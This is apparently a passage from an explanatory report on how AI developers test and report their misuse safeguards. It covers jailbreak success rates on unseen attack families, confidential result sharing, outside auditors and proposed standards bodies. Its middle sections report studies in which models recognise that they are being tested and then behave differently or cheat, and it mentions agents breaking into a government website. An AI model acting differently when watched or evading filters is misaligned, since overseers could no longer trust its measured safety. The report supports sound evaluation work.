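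B can use these differences to decide what to do next. If the first rate were still high, the training would have failed. If the first were low but the second high, the filter would have learned the examples too narrowly, and B might add more varied imitations. Here only the third rate is high, so more training on the same families is unlikely to help. B would do better to look for new families or strengthen protections that don't depend on recognising an attack, such as checking the model's answers for dangerous content.

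The third rate is also the least certain. The 95% Wilson interval for 15 successes on 50 items is about 19% to 44%, and even that is too narrow because the items come from only three families. B should also list the result for each family.

The attack success rate could be higher than even 30%, because the held-out attacks are new to the filter but nobody adjusted them to beat it. B still needs testers who can make those adjustments, and should report their success rate and costs next to the three rates in the table.

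### When the model recognises the test

A benchmark can mislead B even if no item has leaked, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model refuses more often when it recognises a test, B's measured attack success rate will be too low.

Recent system cards often report that models show awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described "concerning hints" of it and a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. Counting such statements can miss awareness that a model doesn't voice. Claude Opus 4.6 voiced awareness less often than its predecessor, but according to a passage of its system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it could often tell tests from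 real use without mentioning it.

Anthropic has since looked inside its models for signs that they recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of a test seemed to influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the card gives little idea of which way the choices changed, or by how much. A developer needs to know both to correct a score.

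Models that recognize a test don't always behave better in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of six models on a test of whether they respect warnings. The models voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of comparable cases from real use, yet all six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Behavior seemed to depend heavily on what the model thought the test was for. The model respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where it guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where it took the warning for a malicious instruction it should resist. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

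Models are plausibly more likely to recognise widely circulated items as tests, since they may have read papers that discuss them, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) checked several open models and found no sign that they had memorised the benchmark it used to study awareness. The model with the strongest outward awareness was the worst at completing the benchmark's text from memory. This doesn't rule out subtler influences, such as having read about similar tests.

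Artificial details look like a more important cause. OpenAI says newer models more easily notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues add that when testers make wildly unrealistic threats, a model may infer it is in an exercise and play along. So keeping items secret won't prevent recognition if the scenarios look fake. A setting that seemed real to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next, so B has to replace old scenarios even when it is sure nobody outside the testing team has seen them.

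B can measure the effect by running the same items with and without a sentence that tells the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports trying this in an environment that tempted models to cheat. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the difference between two successive versions suggests that B should repeat the check for every new model.

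If the extra sentence changes B's attack success rate a lot, the model's behaviour depends on whether it detects a test, and the benchmark score is hard to trust. A small change is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test without being told. B can also compare its results with real attacks in its misuse records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that long-conversation jailbreaks succeed on 1% of test items, but investigators find that 10% of similar attempts by real users worked. B should start by trusting the records and look for what is wrong with the test.

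## Reporting and outside review of results that rest on confidential information

Company B wants to tell its customers that attacks succeed on 30% of test items when they come from families its filter hasn't seen. Readers can't check that figure. B keeps the items secret so that nobody trains on them, rivals shared some of the attacks in confidence, and parts of the transcripts would help a criminal. Readers therefore couldn't tell if B had chosen easy items, or had run five benchmarks and published only the best result.

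### What B can publish

Most of what a reader needs to know is harmless to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing by learning that a benchmark has 450 items or that its grader misses one in ten successful attacks. B can also name most attack families by class. For example, "spreads a request over a long conversation" describes a method that researchers have already written about, and B can withhold the wording that makes it work. If company A's report describes a class of attack that isn't public, B can list it as "one unpublished family".

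After the tests in the last section, B might publish this (all details are invented):

| Item | What B publishes |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a criminal with ordinary accounts get hacking help from B's coding assistant? |
| System | Version 4.2 with its usual filters, tested 3–7 May, account bans off |
| Attacks | Ten families, including long conversations. Some came from other developers in confidence |
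| Training | The filter trained on seven of the ten families, but on none of the test items |
| Attempts | One per item |
| Known attacks | 3 successes on 300 items (1%, 95% interval 0.3–2.9%) |
| Variants | 8 on 100 (8%, interval 4–15%) |
| Unseen families | 15 on 50 (30%, interval 19–44%) |
| Adaptive attackers | In 80 hours each, two testers succeeded on 22 of 40 new requests (55%, interval 40–69%) |
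| Wrongful refusals | 6 of 200 matched harmless requests (3%, interval 1–6%) |
| Grader | A language model flagged 31 replies in the three benchmark tests, and people rejected 5 of them. It caught 54 of 60 known successes |
| Other tests | B ran no other safeguard benchmark on this version |

People confirmed 26 successes, and the grader catches about 90% of successes, so the true number is probably near 29. The 1% rate is for attacks B had prepared for. B allowed one attempt per item, so these rates aren't comparable with a score that allows 15 attempts. The result for adaptive attackers probably matters most to a customer, and B would be most tempted to leave it out.

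B should ask A before it mentions confidential reports at all. The Forum hasn't published its agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether a member may say it used a confidential report. Asking is worthwhile because nobody outside the Forum can judge whether the exchange is useful if no developer ever says which tests came from shared reports.

### STREAM and the Forum's reporting tiers

Developers already have a detailed reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist covers what threat the test relates to, how the developer built and graded it, which version of the model took it and with which safeguards, how uncertain the results are, and how people score on the same questions. It also covers what evidence would show that the developer's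 conclusion is wrong, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

Under STREAM, a developer leaves out details that are too dangerous to publish, shows them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. But STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could fully document a poor test and still comply.

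Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. Between them, the companies at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each could improve a lot by copying the others' reporting practices.

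None of them met the other seven. No report contained an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, or a concrete statement of what would prove the conclusions wrong.

Some of the missing details change what a score means. OpenAI gave o3 an easier form of a virology test, in which the model picks one right answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder form that asks for every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had said which form it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded from the equal scores that progress had stopped.

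Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model outscored them on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder form, so the comparison favors the model. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in so little detail that a reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. A sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped. B could publish a retired item in that form.

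All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and they admit that the grading involved judgement, but they showed the companies their assessments before finishing them. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. The comparison left out red-teaming and uplift studies, which STREAM doesn't cover. To use STREAM for a safeguard benchmark, B would have to add the attack families, the number of attempts and the filter's training data.

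The Frontier Model Forum published a brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, in March 2025. With reporting tiers, a developer prepares several versions of the same result for readers it trusts to different degrees. B could publish the table above, give other Forum members the results for each attack family, and let a government institute read the items and transcripts. In any such system, the public version may overstate what the restricted one supports, so at least one reader needs to see both and say publicly whether the two are consistent.

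### Who can check the secret parts

The reliability of a reviewer's statement depends on how the reviewer checked the results. The reviewer should pick items at random, run them again on the product and grade the replies without seeing B's grades. If B's grader was wrong on 5% of items, a reviewer who regrades 50 random items has a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake. That figure doesn't apply if B picks the 50 items.

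B can also prove that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. Before the first run, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short string that a program calculates from the contents. Changing even one character would produce a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the test items. The reviewer later recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one. B could still prepare five benchmarks and mention only one, so the reviewer should also ask for a list of every test B ran.

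Government institutes have had the access to do this kind of work, and private auditors may soon have it too. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. It is unclear from the announcement whether the auditors will check evaluation results. An auditor also has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it.

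Competitors can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers.

Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. On most of Anthropic's tests, o3 did at least as well as Claude. OpenAI found that the Claude models were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

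Neither company claimed that these were exact comparisons. Each had designed its tests around its own models and knew how to set those up better than the other company's. The models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their launch. If B runs a secret benchmark on A's model, A's servers will record every item, so the two companies would have to agree in advance that A deletes the records and keeps them out of its training data.

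A permanent body could do this more regularly. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned body is called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

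Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they plan to start without it.

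In late September, SAFA was still a plan, and the companies hadn't announced a chief executive. Most of what outsiders knew came from The Information's unnamed sources. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, lists SAFA's intended work: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, defining how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to run enough of them.

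That decision matters a lot for secret benchmarks. If SAFA only writes standards, B will still need someone to check its results. If SAFA runs tests, it could keep a set of items that no developer has seen and test every company's model on them. This would allow a fair comparison between A and B, which neither can make alone.

### Does sharing make tests better?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says sharing has supported its members' safety work, but no one seems to have published a measurement of the effect.

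The closest thing to an independent assessment covers eight earlier voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. One was to share information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%. The six members of the Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, with OpenAI first at 83%.

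Four of the 30 questions covered information sharing: whether a company shared information with other companies, whether it shared with governments, whether it had a forum or mechanism for doing so, and whether that forum passed on information about risks. A company could score full marks on all four without anyone's tests improving. Because the researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, a company could also share a great deal and score nothing. They stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, three months before the Forum announced its agreement. So the study provides little evidence about whether the agreement works, but its main recommendation, that companies publish evidence of how they kept their public promises, applies well to the agreement.

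Indirect evidence suggests that sharing should help. Attacks often transfer between models, and Peng and colleagues found that giving a filter one example of each attack greatly improved it. The best real case is Anthropic's review of its cyber tests, which found three breaches after OpenAI had disclosed its own. But OpenAI's disclosure was public, so although the case shows the value of telling others about a failure, it isn't evidence that the confidential channel added anything.

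The Forum could measure the effect without revealing any attacks. Suppose it collects 40 reports of minor jailbreaks and a neutral team tests each one on the recipients' products. The team then draws lots, sends 20 of the reports immediately and holds the other 20 for two months. At the end of that time it tests all 40 again, using fresh variants. The results might look like this (invented numbers):

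| | Success rate at the start | After two months | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sent immediately | 20% | 6% | 14 points |
| Reports held back | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

The 5-point fall shows how much the products would have improved without sharing, so the effect of sharing is the difference between the two falls, or 9 points. The true effect might be larger, because training on the first 20 attacks may also help against the others. The team couldn't ethically hold back a dangerous jailbreak, so the result would apply only to minor ones.

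This experiment measures whether products get safer. To measure whether tests get better, B could randomly divide its testers into two teams and give only one of them the shared reports. Both teams would work on the same product for the same number of hours. Six months later, B would list the weaknesses that attackers and outside researchers have since found in that version, and count how many each team had already reported. If the team with the reports had found 12 of 20 and the other team 7 (also invented numbers), sharing would look useful, but several companies would need to combine their results before anyone could be confident.

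### Who is left out

Developers outside the Forum, academics and most governments get at most what the six members choose to publish or pass on.

Open-weight developers publish the model itself for anyone to download. They can't repair copies people have already downloaded, so a warning helps them most before release. Users can also remove the refusals from an open model, which makes a list of jailbreaks less valuable to its developer than to B. Reports of dangerous capabilities may be more useful, since the developer can check for the same ability before deciding whether to release the model.

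The main argument against giving more people access is that each new recipient could leak the material. If each organisation with a copy had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six recipients and about 45% with 60. That is a strong reason not to send everyone the instructions for a working attack, but a much weaker reason to keep others from using the tests. A trusted organisation could instead hold the items, run them on an outsider's model and return only the scores. It could test an open-weight model without the developer's help. Retired items from attacks that every affected developer has blocked would be enough for academics to check a grader or a scoring rule.

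Some governments couldn't use the material if they had it. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026. According to the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models that people there use. The article warns that India will end up following standards that others wrote and it can't check.

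In November 2026, after OpenAI agents had got into a government health website, the Australian government announced that it would legally require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan doesn't yet specify which companies it covers or when it starts. The plan also doesn't mention any limit on how the government may use what companies tell it, which may discourage them from reporting fully.

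American proposals mostly concern information that the government has and developers lack. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and industry would pool what they know about attempts to misuse AI. Her main concern is biology. Real cases are rare, and intelligence on people seeking biological weapons is highly classified, so a developer has to guess at much of its threat model. The think tank IAPS has proposed something similar.

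Hersman's example is a June 2026 dispute in which the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government acted over what the company called a narrow jailbreak, one that did not work across many kinds of request. Access returned on 30 June. She thinks the two sides had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went. An agreed test could have measured how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked on and how often, although the two sides might still have disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

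The same dispute shows why a fusion centre would be hard to start. A developer that has just lost two products over a jailbreak will think carefully before telling the government about the next one. Hersman accepts that trust is low. Few people can see classified information, so a centre built around it would also probably do little for foreign developers or academics.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron's office published on 9 November 2026, includes more of the people the Forum leaves out. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and test results. They also promised to share timely information about serious incidents and early warning signs, and to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing it would help.

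The list of signatories has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies and describes the list as still open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as non-members Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

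*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak and sets no common limits on risk. BetaKit adds that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing its practices.

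The promise to publish is more specific, but it depends on who decides what counts as sensitive. If B decides alone, it could publish its 1% success rate on known attacks and withhold the 55% rate for adaptive attackers as too dangerous to reveal. A standard format with a line for adaptive attacks would make that harder, because readers would see that B had left the line blank and could ask an outside reviewer why.
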